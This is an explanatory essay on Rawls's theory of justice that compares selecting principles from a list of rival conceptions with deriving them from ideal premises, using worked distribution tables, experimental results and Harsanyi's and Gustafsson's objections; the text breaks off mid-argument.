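# Selecting Principles of Justice from Rival Theories versus Deriving Them from Ideal Premises

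## Two ways of arguing for principles of justice

Principles of justice are general standards for judging how a society's main institutions distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. Philosophers argue for them in two broad ways. Some compare known candidates and ask which one people would choose from a fair standpoint. Others start from a moral ideal or a set of formal axioms and try to show that a particular principle follows. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made the first way famous, and much of the debate's vocabulary is his. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) set out to build a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, the view that institutions are just when they produce as much satisfaction as possible.

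### Why conceptions of justice compete

Suppose three friends run a food stall for a summer and make a profit of £9,000. One supplied the van. Another worked twice as many hours as each of her partners. The third is deep in debt. None of them could have earned much alone, so all three want the stall to continue, but each would also like a bigger share. Splitting the profit equally gives each friend £3,000. Splitting it by hours worked gives the hardest worker £4,500 and her partners £2,250 each. The van's owner objects that both methods ignore the van, and the friend in debt thinks need should count too.

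All three still agree that a division by height would be arbitrary and that their claims should be properly balanced. Rawls calls what they share the concept of justice. A conception of justice makes this concept specific. It is a set of principles, ranked by priority, for assigning rights, duties and social advantages, and it determines which differences between people matter. Rawls concedes that the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions". Applying rules consistently does not settle them either, since officials could do so in an unjust caste society.

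Self-interest explains part of the disagreement, but Rawls also traces rival conceptions of justice to different ideas of what a society is. Someone who sees society as a means of producing satisfaction will ask how much satisfaction there is in total, while someone who sees it as cooperation among equals will ask whether each of them has reason to accept the terms.

The stall illustration is misleading in one respect. Rawls's subject is the basic structure of society, meaning the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, including property, markets and the family. A friend who dislikes the stall's terms can leave, but nobody chooses the society they are born into, and its institutions shape their prospects from the start. Rawls therefore warns that common-sense intuitions about handing out goods to particular, known people may be a poor guide to designing institutions.

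### Rawls's vocabulary

Rawls observes that a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while if he knew he was poor, he would most likely propose the contrary. Rawls's remedy is the original position, an imagined situation in which parties representing free and equal citizens agree on principles of justice. The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their social position, their talents and even their values, so that they cannot tilt the principles in their own favour. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology.

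The effect of the veil is easier to see by comparison with John Locke's seventeenth-century contract theory, in which people know their own sex, wealth and class when they agree to terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Locke assumed that most people would rationally give up equal political rights in exchange for the benefits of political society, leaving a small class of propertied men to vote and hold office. Behind the veil, that bargain looks much worse, because any party might turn out to represent someone without a vote.

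Each party tries to do as well as possible for the person he represents and takes no interest, benevolent or envious, in how the others fare. But the veil hides what that person wants out of life, so Rawls has the parties choose by primary goods, preferring more of these to less. Primary goods are things that people want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

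Critics have objected that the agreement in the original position binds nobody because nobody actually made it. Rawls replies that the conditions of the original position are ones "we do in fact accept", or that reflection could persuade us to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as a device for discovery and justification. It draws out the consequences of convictions people already hold rather than creating new obligations, so its force depends on whether people do hold those convictions.

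Rawls argues that the parties would choose his own conception, the two principles of justice:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive scheme of basic liberties that is compatible with the same scheme for everyone. The basic liberties include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest.
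2. Social and economic inequalities must satisfy two conditions. They must attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach (fair equality of opportunity), and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle).

The principles are ranked by priority, so a society may not sacrifice its citizens' basic liberties for economic growth, even if the citizens seem willing to give up some political rights for a large enough economic gain. Fair equality of opportunity also takes priority over the difference principle.

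The main rival is average utility, the principle that institutions should maximise average well-being. The older, classical form of utilitarianism maximises total well-being. The two principles rank outcomes identically when the population size is fixed, but their rankings can differ when it can grow. A hundred people at level 10 have a total of 1,000, and three hundred people at level 4 have a total of 1,200, so classical utilitarianism favours the larger and poorer population. Rawls treats average utility as the stronger rival because he thinks the parties would rather keep the average high.

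Average utility and the difference principle can lead to different choices. Suppose a society has three equally sized groups and can adopt one of three economic schemes, all of which respect the basic liberties and fair opportunity.

| Scheme | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 30 | 19 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 50 | 26 |

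Strict equality selects scheme A. The difference principle selects B, where the worst-off group is better off than under A or C. Average utility selects C, although the worst-off group has less there than under A. Rawls measures people's positions by their primary goods and utilitarians by their satisfaction, so the example works only if the table's figures can stand for both.

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which principles and considered moral judgments fit together after each has been adjusted in light of the other. Some judgments serve as provisional fixed points, such as Rawls's examples that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. People are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, and they may look to principles for guidance there. If the original position yields a principle that clashes with a firm judgment, Rawls allows us either to redescribe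 the original position or to give up the judgment, even if it is one of the fixed points.

### Selection and derivation

To argue for principles by selection is to show that they would be chosen from a list of conceptions of justice, from a particular standpoint and under stated conditions. In Rawls's case the standpoint is the original position, and the list contains his two principles, several forms of utilitarianism and a few other candidates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, it would be too fanciful to credit the parties in the original position with the capacity to invent principles, so the theorist has to give them a list.

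Derivation is a method of arguing for principles by showing that they follow from premises, without using a list of rival candidates. The resulting principle may be one that nobody has formulated before. The premises may be formal axioms about rational preference, or they may include an ideal premise, which states a moral ideal such as equal respect for persons. An ideal premise is unrelated to "ideal theory", Rawls's name for the study of principles on the assumption that everyone complies with them.

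Both methods rely on moral ideals. The original position, for example, rests on an ideal of citizens as free and equal persons who can form their own idea of a good life and act from a sense of justice. In selection, that ideal shapes the standpoint from which principles are chosen, but the candidate principles come from other sources, largely the history of political philosophy.

Selecting principles from rival theories can be as rigorous as deriving them from ideal premises. Rawls wanted his argument to become strictly deductive, "a kind of moral geometry", and admitted that his actual reasoning fell far short of that. Had he reached that goal, his argument would still have been a selection, because it would have proved that parties in the original position choose the two principles from a given list of options.

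Even the veil of ignorance can serve either method, as shown by an argument that Rawls examines and rejects. In this argument, a single rational person must decide which of several societies to join. At first he knows his own abilities and can estimate how he would fare in each. He then loses that knowledge, along with any knowledge of his preferences, and assumes that he has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. In a society of n people his expected well-being is (1/n)u₁ + … + (1/n)uₙ, which is the society's average well-being. If he wants the best prospect, he will join the society with the highest average, as the principle of average utility requires. He reaches this choice by comparing societies, without looking at a list of principles. Rawls notes that this reasoning, if it were sound, "would sidestep entirely the problem of how to present the alternatives". The Internet Encyclopedia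 of Philosophy credits an argument of this kind to the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1953, well before Rawls's book.

Rawls's reply challenges a premise. The chooser has no evidence that his chances are equal, only the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one knows nothing about them. Rawls thinks that people making so grave a choice, partly on behalf of their descendants, would not rely on that rule. Philosophers have long disputed whether he is right, but the form of his reply is typical. Anyone who wants to resist a derivation must either find a gap in the reasoning or deny a premise. A critic of selection can do either, and can also name a good candidate that was missing from the list.

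Rawls himself sometimes argues in a way that looks more like derivation. Early in the book he suggests that once we decide to look for a conception that stops people from exploiting accidents of talent and social background for political and economic advantage, "we are led to these principles". That decision is close to an ideal premise, and he draws the conclusion from it without comparing rival theories. But the premise alone does not show why the difference principle is better than strict equality, which would also stop people from exploiting such accidents, or a generous guaranteed minimum, which perhaps would too. Rawls presents the thought as an intuitive idea and leaves the official argument to the parties in the original position.

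A philosopher who argues by selection aims to show that one conception of justice is better than its known rivals. Rawls thought this comparison enough for a start, and would be satisfied if the conditions of the original position could at least rank the main traditional conceptions. The result is only as good as the standpoint from which the conceptions are compared. Rawls says that a reader may find the original position reasonable and still reject his principles, or the reverse.

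A philosopher who argues by derivation makes a stronger claim, that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the principle, whatever rivals may turn up later. But the argument then depends entirely on its premises. Premises weak enough for everybody to grant may not single out any principle, and if they are strong enough to single one out, an opponent will probably find one of them to deny. Rawls held that a conception of justice "cannot be deduced from self-evident premises" and that its justification lies in the mutual support of many considerations. This leaves room for derivation from premises that are not self-evident, such as a commitment to equal respect, but an argument of this kind gives people who do not share the commitment no reason to accept its conclusion.

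## The claim that a suitable conception is enough

In a late restatement of his theory, Rawls admits that an argument from a given list of conceptions of justice cannot show that the one selected is the best possible. His sufficiency claim is that such an argument may still be enough for his "first and minimum objective", which is to find a conception that can specify a suitable moral basis for democratic institutions and hold its own against the known alternatives.

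An earlier version of the claim appears in Rawls's (1981) lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*. Its "initial aim" is to show that the two principles make better sense of freedom and equality in a democracy than three traditional rivals do. The rivals are utilitarianism, perfectionism (which directs institutions to promote human excellence) and intuitionism (which balances several principles by judgment, with no fixed ranking). Rawls says this aim doesn't require him to show that the parties would choose the two principles from every list, however long. If libertarians object that their principles are missing, the theorist adds them and repeats the comparison. Rawls expects the two principles to win again, and libertarians would then have to attack the original position itself.

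### Rawls's doubt about a complete list

Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that the parties would ideally choose among all possible conceptions of justice. But nobody knows how to describe all of them, and even if somebody did, the parties might overlook the best. There may not even be a best, since for every conception there could be another that is better. So he gives the parties a short list and has them compare its entries in pairs, which he calls an unsatisfactory way to proceed. The parties choose his two principles if they all prefer them to each of the others.

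At the end of the book he concedes more, doubting that the two principles would come first on "anything resembling a complete list". This doubt is more serious because he assumes here that the number of reasonable and practicable conceptions is effectively finite, given some limit on their complexity. In an endless series of ever better conceptions, every conception would be worse than some other, so this would be no special fault in the two principles. But a finite set with a consistent ranking must have at least one member that is not worse than any other. If the two principles don't meet that condition, some practicable conception is better, and philosophers have either missed it or left it off the list.

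Rawls thinks it would still follow from his argument that a finally adequate theory, if there is one, would look more like his contract view than like any of the other doctrines he compared. He adds that he has not strictly proved even this, and the inference needs the further assumption that similar conceptions are about equally good. A surveyor who measures the altitude at five points in thick fog cannot conclude that the summit is near the highest of them, because that point may be on a foothill. The guess is reasonable only if the ground rises fairly smoothly, and it is hard to say whether the quality of conceptions of justice varies as smoothly. A slightly different list of basic liberties would probably change little. But replacing the difference principle with average utility also changes just one component, and in the earlier table of three economic schemes it lowered the worst-off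 group from 12 to 8.

### The argument in three premises

Rawls does not set out the sufficiency claim as a formal argument, but his writings support this reconstruction:

1. The purpose of a conception of justice is to give citizens a public basis of justification.
2. An adequate conception can serve that purpose, even if a better one exists.
3. Selection from a list of known conceptions can show that a conception is adequate.

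It follows that selection can be enough without identifying the best conception.

A public basis of justification is a shared point of view from which citizens can show one another whether their institutions are just, using reasons they all recognise. Suppose a city bans a small sect from holding services. If the officials and the sect both accept equal liberty of conscience, they can argue about whether the ban violates it. If the officials instead appeal to a theology that the sect rejects, the two sides have no shared premise to argue from. Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, calls his aim practical for this reason. He presents his conception as a possible basis for "informed and willing political agreement" between free and equal citizens, not as true. Citizens of a democracy disagree deeply about religion and philosophy, and he thinks only autocratic state power could end this disagreement.

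The first premise seems accurate as a statement of what Rawls is trying to do, though someone who wants to know what justice is, whether or not people could ever agree about it, will find this purpose too narrow. The premise also limits what he can conclude, because a conception could serve very well as a public basis of justification and still be mistaken about justice.

The second premise has a good deal in its favour. Judges and legislators cannot appeal to a conception that nobody has formulated, and if no best conception exists, insisting on one would be pointless. Rawls sometimes uses stronger language. In the 1985 article he says the original position is meant to work out the "most appropriate principles" for realising liberty and equality, but he is choosing among traditional conceptions and their variants, so he means the most appropriate of those.

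Settling for an adequate conception could still be a serious mistake if a much better one turned up after it was too late to switch. The parties in the original position make a single agreement, but the philosophers who set up that position can repeat the exercise. In the 1981 lecture Rawls describes how they might improve the list of basic liberties. They start with any list that achieves the initial aim, then look for a second list that the parties would prefer to the first, and go on until they can no longer tell the candidates apart by philosophical reflection. They then keep the last preferred list and leave the details to constitution-makers, legislators and judges, who know more about the particular society. People who can revise their conception this way lose little by starting with a merely adequate one, but they would lose more if the first choice were hard to undo, as it may be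 with the values of AI systems.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose the list contained only a hereditary caste system, a military dictatorship and rule by the richest families. The parties would rank one of these first, perhaps rule by the richest families, but it would still be useless as a moral basis for democracy. A ranking (A > B > C) doesn't show whether A is adequate, because adequacy means meeting some standard t (A ≥ t), and a ranking contains no information about t.

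Selection can therefore establish only half of what Rawls set out to show. If the parties would choose the two principles over the known alternatives, the principles are at least as good as those alternatives, but they may still not be a suitable moral basis for democratic institutions. Rawls's actual list is much better than the one with the caste system, since it includes the leading theories in moral philosophy, and he denies that all lists are equally arbitrary. Choosing from a better list makes an inadequate result less likely, but anyone who relies on this must already believe that at least one of the traditional theories is adequate, and the selection gives no grounds for that belief.

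The original position includes a few tests that a conception must pass whatever its rivals are like. Its principles must be general, which rules out a principle that everyone should serve one named person. They must also be suitable for public recognition. In the late restatement, Rawls adds that a society governed by the principles must produce in its citizens a sense of justice strong enough to support them. *A Theory of Justice* is more lenient and requires only that a conception not be so unstable that another would be preferable. These tests rule out some bad conceptions, but a caste system could perhaps pass them all if its principles used no proper names and its members sincerely believed in it.

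Rawls comes closer to an absolute standard when he lists what a principle for distributing income and wealth should do. It should allow the inequalities that an industrial economy needs, express reciprocity between citizens, and address differences in life prospects due to class and native talent. Citizens should be able to check whether their society satisfies it and to understand the reasons for it. Rawls then compares the difference principle with the other available principles, asking whether it meets these requirements as well as, if not better than, they do, rather than simply checking whether it meets each one.

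### Whether reflective equilibrium supplies the standard

Reflective equilibrium seems able to supply the missing standard, because considered judgments do not depend on which conceptions are on the list. For example, a conception that permitted racial discrimination would fail that standard even if the parties ranked it first.

Reflective equilibrium gives Rawls's difference principle much weaker support than it gives the equal liberties. A mixed conception could keep the equal liberties and fair opportunity but replace the difference principle with maximising average utility above a guaranteed minimum. Both this conception and Rawls's two principles forbid religious persecution and racial discrimination, so our fixed judgments against those practices give no reason to prefer either. The two conceptions disagree about how to distribute wealth, where Rawls says our judgments are least certain.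 This does not refute the sufficiency claim, which requires one adequate conception and is compatible with there being two. Selection is still useful for choosing between conceptions that both pass the test.

There is also a danger of circularity. Rawls conjectures that for each traditional conception there is some description of the initial situation in which the parties would choose it. One description leads to average utility, for instance, and another to classical utilitarianism. If theorists may redescribe the situation whenever its result clashes with a firm judgment, they can probably always get a match, and the match then proves very little. The conditions in the description therefore have to be plausible on their own. Hiding people's wealth from them, for example, seems fair before anyone has worked out which principles they would choose. If such a condition leads to principles that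 fit our firm judgments, that is some evidence for the principles, because they might not have fit. A condition that theorists add only to rescue a judgment provides no such evidence.

Rawls again mixes the two kinds of assessment when he sums up how his theory has done. He says that principles and judgments fit together "reasonably well, at least in comparison with alternative theories". He is also aware that considered convictions differ between societies and change over time.

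The third premise can be repaired only by weakening it to the claim that selection and reflective equilibrium together can show that a conception is adequate for people who share certain judgments. This may be enough for Rawls's purpose, because he holds that justification always starts from something the two sides have in common.

### A possible route from the short list to the best conception

Rawls mentions one way in which parties choosing from a short list might still arrive at the best conception. As they compare the candidates, they may discover which features of a society's basic structure they care about. Suppose there are only two such features: the greatest equal liberty, and social and economic advantages that work for the common good while softening the effects of natural talent and social background. Suppose also that the principle of equal liberty is the "natural maximum" of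 the first feature, meaning that no other principle could secure more of it, and that the difference principle, constrained by fair equality of opportunity, is the natural maximum of the second. Then no conception, even one nobody has thought of, could improve on either feature. Leaving aside the problem of priority, the two principles would be optimal.

The list would have served only to discover what the parties care about. Once they knew that, the rest of the argument would not need the list and would really be a derivation. Rawls puts all of this conditionally, says it would not be profitable to speculate further, and returns to the weaker claim about his list.

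He was probably wise to do so. The requirement about social and economic advantages combines two demands that can conflict. In the earlier table, strict equality does most to soften the effects of talent and background, since everyone ends up at 10. The difference principle's scheme makes every group better off but spreads them out from 12 to 30. The difference principle is one way of balancing the two demands, and calling it their natural maximum assumes that this balance is the right one.

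Rawls later rewrote the principle of liberty as well, replacing "the most extensive total system" of liberties with "a fully adequate scheme" in the 1981 lecture. An adequate scheme need not maximize anything. He also says that the basic liberties are bound to conflict and need adjusting to one another, and that he gives no priority to "liberty as such". If there are only particular liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote, and they don't all contribute to a single quantity, it is unclear what the greatest amount of liberty would be.

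Even if liberty could be measured, the problem of priority would remain. Suppose one constitution scores 10 for liberty and gives the worst-off group an income of 12, while another scores 9 for liberty and gives that group 15. The principle of equal liberty favours the first constitution and the difference principle favours the second. Rawls puts liberty first, so he would choose the first constitution however large the gain in income. Somebody willing to give up one unit of liberty for two of income would choose the second. The natural maximum argument supports both principles but gives no reason to rank one above the other. Since a conception of justice includes an order of priority, the argument would be compatible with several conceptions even if all its assumptions were true.

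### From one conception to a family

In his last writings Rawls no longer looks for a single conception that everyone should accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes public reason as the kind of reasoning that officials and citizens owe one another on fundamental political questions. Its content comes from a family of reasonable liberal conceptions, and his own theory, justice as fairness, "is but one" of these. Each of them lists certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities, gives these special priority over the general good, and ensures that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms.

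The conceptions in the family share the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept those terms without domination, manipulation or the pressure of an inferior social position. Rawls thinks that slavery fails this test, as does denying women the vote or making it depend on property. Citizens will disagree about which conception in the family is the most reasonable, but they accept that all of them are reasonable, "even if barely so". When they reason in this way, a law that the majority supports binds those who would have preferred another. The original position becomes one way among others of identifying principles. Rawls also expects the family to gain new conceptions and lose older ones, since otherwise groups that emerge from social change might have no political voice. In a 1998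 letter, reprinted in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he complains that readers had taken that book to be about justice as fairness, which now had only "a minor role".

This changes the sufficiency claim considerably. A conception is adequate if it meets the criterion of reciprocity and has the common features of the family, even if the parties in the original position would have chosen a different one. Average utility on its own fails this standard because it gives the basic liberties no special priority over the general good. The mixed conception with a guaranteed minimum seems to pass if the minimum is high enough. Rawls still prefers the difference principle, but a society that rejects it can have legitimate laws.

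The new standard leaves a lot to interpretation, however, especially the word "adequate". Van Rooy (2018), in *The Challenge of Public Reason*, argues that Rawls's account permits more disagreement about justice than Rawls acknowledged. Rawls expected public reason to favour extensive regulation and redistribution. Van Rooy thinks that a classical liberal conception, with strong property rights and broad freedom of contract, could probably meet the formal definition of a public reason too. He then argues for a stricter test that requires a conception to be acceptable from the perspective of citizens with disabilities as well. He thinks most classical liberal conceptions fail this test, even if they include a basic income. Rawls and a classical liberal might both accept the criterion of reciprocity and still disagree about whether a basic income is adequate for a person who needs costly daily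 care. To settle that, they would have to argue about what citizens need, and knowing how the parties had ranked the theories on Rawls's list would not help.

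## Dependence on the list and on the chooser's reasoning

Even if Rawls's result is read only as a ranking of known conceptions of justice, it faces two objections. His principles might win only because of which alternatives are on the list, and choosers given the same list might pick different principles if they reason differently about how to choose without knowing who they are.

### Three schemes on one list

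Suppose a society has three classes of equal size. It already secures the basic liberties and fair opportunity, and only has to choose among three feasible economic schemes for distributing income. The table gives lifetime incomes in units of £50,000, so 2 means £100,000 over a lifetime. Assume that income stands in for well-being, and that 10 covers the essential needs of a decent life while 2 does not.

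| Principle | Poorest class | Middle class | Richest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 30 | 58 | 30 |
| Average utility with a floor of 10 | 10 | 24 | 47 | 27 |
| Difference principle | 14 | 18 | 25 | 19 |

The case for the difference principle is strong if plain average utility is the only rival. A party who agrees to average utility may be condemning the person he represents to a life on 2, and he can rule this out by choosing the difference principle, under which nobody gets less than 14. Rawls presents this reasoning through maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks maximin is sensible when three conditions hold, at least to a high degree: the chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities, he cares little about gains above what he can guarantee, and the other options have outcomes he could not accept, such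 as a life on 2. Rawls's own case against average utility is stronger still, because he compares average utility with his two principles as a whole. Used alone, average utility might allow a majority to restrict the religious freedom of a small minority, and he thinks no responsible trustee would take that risk for more income.

The case is much weaker against average utility with a floor. The worst outcome is now 10, which is tolerable by assumption. A party who prefers the floor to the difference principle risks losing 4 but could gain 6 or 22. If he thinks the middle and richest classes equally likely, the floor gives him the higher expected income unless his chance of landing in the poorest class is above 7/9 (about 78%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that maximin is reasonable only when the list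 contains a single acceptable option, and that a conception with an adequate floor is a second one. Rawls came to agree. In the late restatement of his theory, he says that maximin gives the difference principle little support and calls his failure to explain this in the earlier book a serious fault.

The example also shows how the choice can depend on the list. A chooser might refuse any scheme that leaves someone below 10 and then take the highest average. If his list contains only average utility and the difference principle, he chooses the difference principle. If somebody adds the floor, the same reasoning leads him to choose the floor.

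Rawls included several mixed conceptions on his list, though he admits that they are much harder to argue against than utilitarianism. He adds that even if the parties chose one of them, he would still achieve one of his chief aims, which is to offer an alternative to classical utilitarianism, since all the mixed conceptions put the equal liberties first.

Rawls originally objected that nobody can say where to set the floor. If the three schemes in the table are the only feasible ones, a floor of 2 leads to the average utility scheme and a floor of 14 leads to the difference principle's scheme. Rawls suggested that someone who keeps adjusting the floor until it seems right may be following the difference principle without knowing it. In 1986 the philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered that a floor can have its own basis in what people need for a decent life. Rawls accepted this answer and withdrew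 his suggestion.

Rawls then relied mainly on reciprocity and stability. Moving from the difference principle to the floor takes 4 from the poorest class and gives 22 to the richest, and he thinks free and equal citizens could not regard this as fair cooperation. The parties are not supposed to be moved by fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they should still care because they must agree in good faith, and so must expect the people they represent to be able to live with the result. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. A poor class with its essential needs met would probably not revolt, he says, but its members might become withdrawn and cynical and stop thinking of the society as theirs.

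This is an empirical conjecture about how people would react. The encyclopedia supports it by citing the low political participation of the poor in existing welfare states. The evidence is suggestive but rather indirect, because the mixed conception in Rawls's comparison also guarantees fair opportunity and prevents wealth from buying political influence, and few welfare states do either. Rawls says this comparison is less decisive than the one with plain average utility.

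### Whether comparisons in pairs produce a winner

To win, the two principles must beat every other conception in Rawls's pairwise comparisons. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its pairs a Condorcet winner. A list can have at most one Condorcet winner and may have none.

Pairwise comparisons are most likely to produce no overall winner when each rests on a different ground. A chooser might prefer the difference principle to average utility because it prevents destitution. He might prefer average utility to the floor because it doesn't require him to pick a number. And he might prefer the floor to the difference principle because it meets everyone's essential needs and gives a higher average. Each preference has some merit, but every option loses one comparison.

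Rawls does use different grounds against different rivals. He stresses the basic liberties and the worst outcomes against average utility, and publicity, reciprocity and stability against the floor. This is harmless as long as the parties weigh all the relevant reasons in every comparison and only the decisive reasons differ. The imagined chooser's preferences form a cycle because he considers one reason at a time. But Rawls concedes that the parties could appeal to indefinitely many considerations, and that he can only trust that the ones he has left out would not change the balance.

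A chooser who applies one exact rule throughout can also run into trouble. One such rule is minimax regret, associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. A person's regret under a scheme is the gap between what he gets and the most he could have got in the same class under another scheme on the list. The chooser picks the scheme whose largest regret is smallest. The next table gives the largest regret for each scheme in the example.

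| List | Average utility | Floor of 10 | Difference principle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility and floor | 8 | 11 | – | Average utility |
| Average utility and difference principle | 12 | – | 33 | Average utility |
| All three | 12 | 11 | 33 | Floor |

Average utility wins when paired with either alternative, but the floor wins when all three are on the list. Although the difference principle comes last, adding it changes the result because it would give the poorest class 14, which raises the regret of anyone left with 2 from 8 to 12.

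Rawls's parties don't base their choice on regret. A chooser who uses pure maximin, or who maximises expected income, scores each scheme independently of the others on the list, so adding a scheme that scores lower than the best one cannot change the choice. Rawls's more cautious use of maximin is slightly more sensitive to the list, because whether the parties should use the rule at all depends on whether the list contains another acceptable option.

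### The best of a bad lot

A list can also be defective in a way that nobody can notice. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem about scientists who infer that the best available explanation is true. Scientists can compare only the theories that somebody has thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, they need a prior reason to believe that the truth is probably among the theories they compared, and the comparison itself doesn't give them one.

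The same argument applies to conceptions of justice that nobody has formulated yet. The difference principle was once one of them. Rawls first stated it in print in 1967, so even a careful list of the leading theories in 1950 would have left it out. If Rawls is right that his principles are better than the traditional ones, the conception chosen from that list would not have been the best practicable one. There is no particular reason to think that his was the last good conception to be discovered.

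Van Fraassen's argument affects how firmly people should hold the principles that win Rawls's comparison, and it gives reason to question the choice of list. It does not refute Rawls, who never claimed that the winning principles were the best possible.

Rawls grants that any list is somewhat arbitrary, but defends his own as less arbitrary than one that omits the leading traditional theories. He regards these theories as a historical consensus about which moral conceptions seem reasonable and practicable so far. He expects philosophers to work out others in time, which will test the leading conception more severely. Meanwhile, he says, "we can advance in no other way".

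This is a good reply to anyone who suspects Rawls of choosing weak opponents. Able critics have examined utilitarianism for more than two centuries, so a theory that beats it has beaten a serious rival. The reply answers van Fraassen less well, because a tradition contains the theories its members thought worth defending, and most of the writers in Rawls's tradition were European men who worked before women could vote. Other people might well have proposed other conceptions of justice.

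Rawls deliberately omits some conceptions from the list, including those that prescribe different principles for different circumstances, such as average utility for rich societies and the difference principle for poor ones. He assumes that some deeper principle must explain why each principle suits its circumstances, and that this deeper principle belongs on the list instead.

Rawls is more welcoming to libertarians. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if it arose through just acquisition and voluntary transfer, whatever its shape. On this view, any row of the first table could be just, depending on how people came by their incomes. Rawls repeats in his late restatement that libertarians may add such principles to the list. He is confident that the parties would still choose his own principles, and he seems right to be, since a libertarian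 principle does not guarantee the poorest class any particular income, even one as low as 2.

Libertarians can object to the original position itself because the parties do not know who made or earned what, which are the facts that matter most to a libertarian. Adding a principle to the list does little for its supporters if the parties cannot consider their main reason for it. Rawls acknowledges this and says that the argument continues from there, but the dispute is then about the original position, and extending the list cannot settle it.

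### Experiments with real choosers

Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey put a version of Rawls's choice to real people, in experiments they published in 1987. The participants were students in groups of five. Each student first studied four principles for distributing income and practised applying them to sample distributions. The principles were:

- to maximise the lowest income, which is the difference principle applied to income alone;
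- to maximise the average income;
- to maximise the average income subject to a floor;
- to maximise the average income subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The group then discussed the principles and could adopt one only if everyone agreed. If it wanted a floor or a limit on the gap, it also had to agree on the amount. The experimenters used the adopted principle to pick an income distribution, randomly assigned each student to one of its income classes, and paid the students accordingly. The students therefore chose a principle without knowing how well off they would be under it.

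All 44 groups reached agreement, and 35 of them (80%) chose the average with a floor. No group chose the difference principle, and the other nine chose one of the two remaining principles.

The experiments show that real people can reach unanimous agreement on a principle of distribution under conditions somewhat like a veil of ignorance. They also suggest that the mixed conception is the difference principle's most serious rival in practice as well as in theory. The experimenters' choice of list surely mattered. If they had left out the floor, the 35 groups that chose it would have had to choose something else, and we cannot tell from the results what they would have chosen.

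None of this can show what Rawls's parties would choose. The parties are fictional, and their choice follows from how Rawls describes them. The students played once for small sums, whereas the parties choose the terms on which people will live their whole lives. The students also knew their own values and attitudes to risk. Because a random draw assigned them to income classes, they had a factual basis for estimating their chances, which Rawls denies to the parties.

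The results are more relevant to Rawls's hope that actual citizens will come to share a public basis of justification. He grants that the difference principle may have little support in public culture now. The students' choices suggest that explaining the principle and allowing some discussion may not be enough to change this. But an afternoon in a laboratory cannot test his conjecture that people who live for decades on a guaranteed minimum will feel excluded.

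### Harsanyi and Rawls on maximin

John Harsanyi, the economist who used a veil of ignorance to argue for average utility, attacked maximin in a 1975 review of Rawls's book, arguing that anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. He imagined a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but must fly there to take it. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of staying is keeping the tedious job, so under maximin he must stay, however unlikely a crash is.

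If the parties instead reasoned from equal chances, as Harsanyi recommended, they would compare 30, 27 and 19 in the three-class example and choose average utility. (He also gave formal proofs in support of utilitarianism, which start from axioms about rational preference.)

Rawls agrees that maximin would be irrational as a general rule and says he never proposed it as one. The New Yorker's situation does not meet his conditions, because the man can look up accident statistics and has good reason to want more than a tedious job. The parties have no comparable statistics about their society. Rawls attributes their caution to their role as trustees for other people's most important interests, not to an unusual fear of uncertainty.

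Much of the dispute is about the value of gains above the guaranteed level. Suppose a party follows Harsanyi and treats the three classes as equally likely, but values each unit of income above 14 only a tenth as much as a unit below it. Under the difference principle, the three classes then score 14, 14.4 and 15.1, averaging 14.5. Under the floor, they score 10, 15 and 17.3, averaging 14.1. Under the average utility scheme, they score 2, 15.6 and 18.4, averaging 12. This party chooses the difference principle's scheme without using maximin, and would do so whenever units above 14 were worth less than one seventh as much as those below.

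Which principle wins depends on the, point at which extra income becomes less valuable. If that point is 10, where essential needs are met, the floor beats the difference principle as long as further income has any value. The veil of ignorance doesn't determine whether the right point is 10 or 14. That depends on what citizens need to live as free and equal members of their society, and people who disagree about this will disagree about which principle wins.

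Rawls accepts that a utility function of this shape could represent his argument. He thinks nearly any conception of justice can be written as maximising a suitably designed function, so this does not make him a utilitarian. His function would be based on an ideal of citizenship, whereas a utilitarian's is based on what people actually want or enjoy. But then his chooser and Harsanyi's differ by design, so we should expect them to choose differently.

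### An objection without equal chances

In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) grants Rawls that the parties are not allowed to assume equal chances, but argues that they would still reject the difference principle. His argument uses only risks that have a factual basis and that people will face within their society. He thinks the parties may consider these risks because principles of justice have to cover how such risks are distributed.

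In the simplest case, a society of two people, Alice and Bob, must choose between two basic structures. Alice and Bob could also stand for two halves of a population. Structure A has a 50% chance of giving Alice a well-being of 5 and Bob 1, and a 50% chance of the reverse. Structure B gives each of them 2. If the difference principle applies to final outcomes, it requires B, because someone is certain to end up with 1 under A. But A gives each person an expected well-being of 3, so a party can see that B is the worse prospect for the person he represents, whether that is Alice or Bob.

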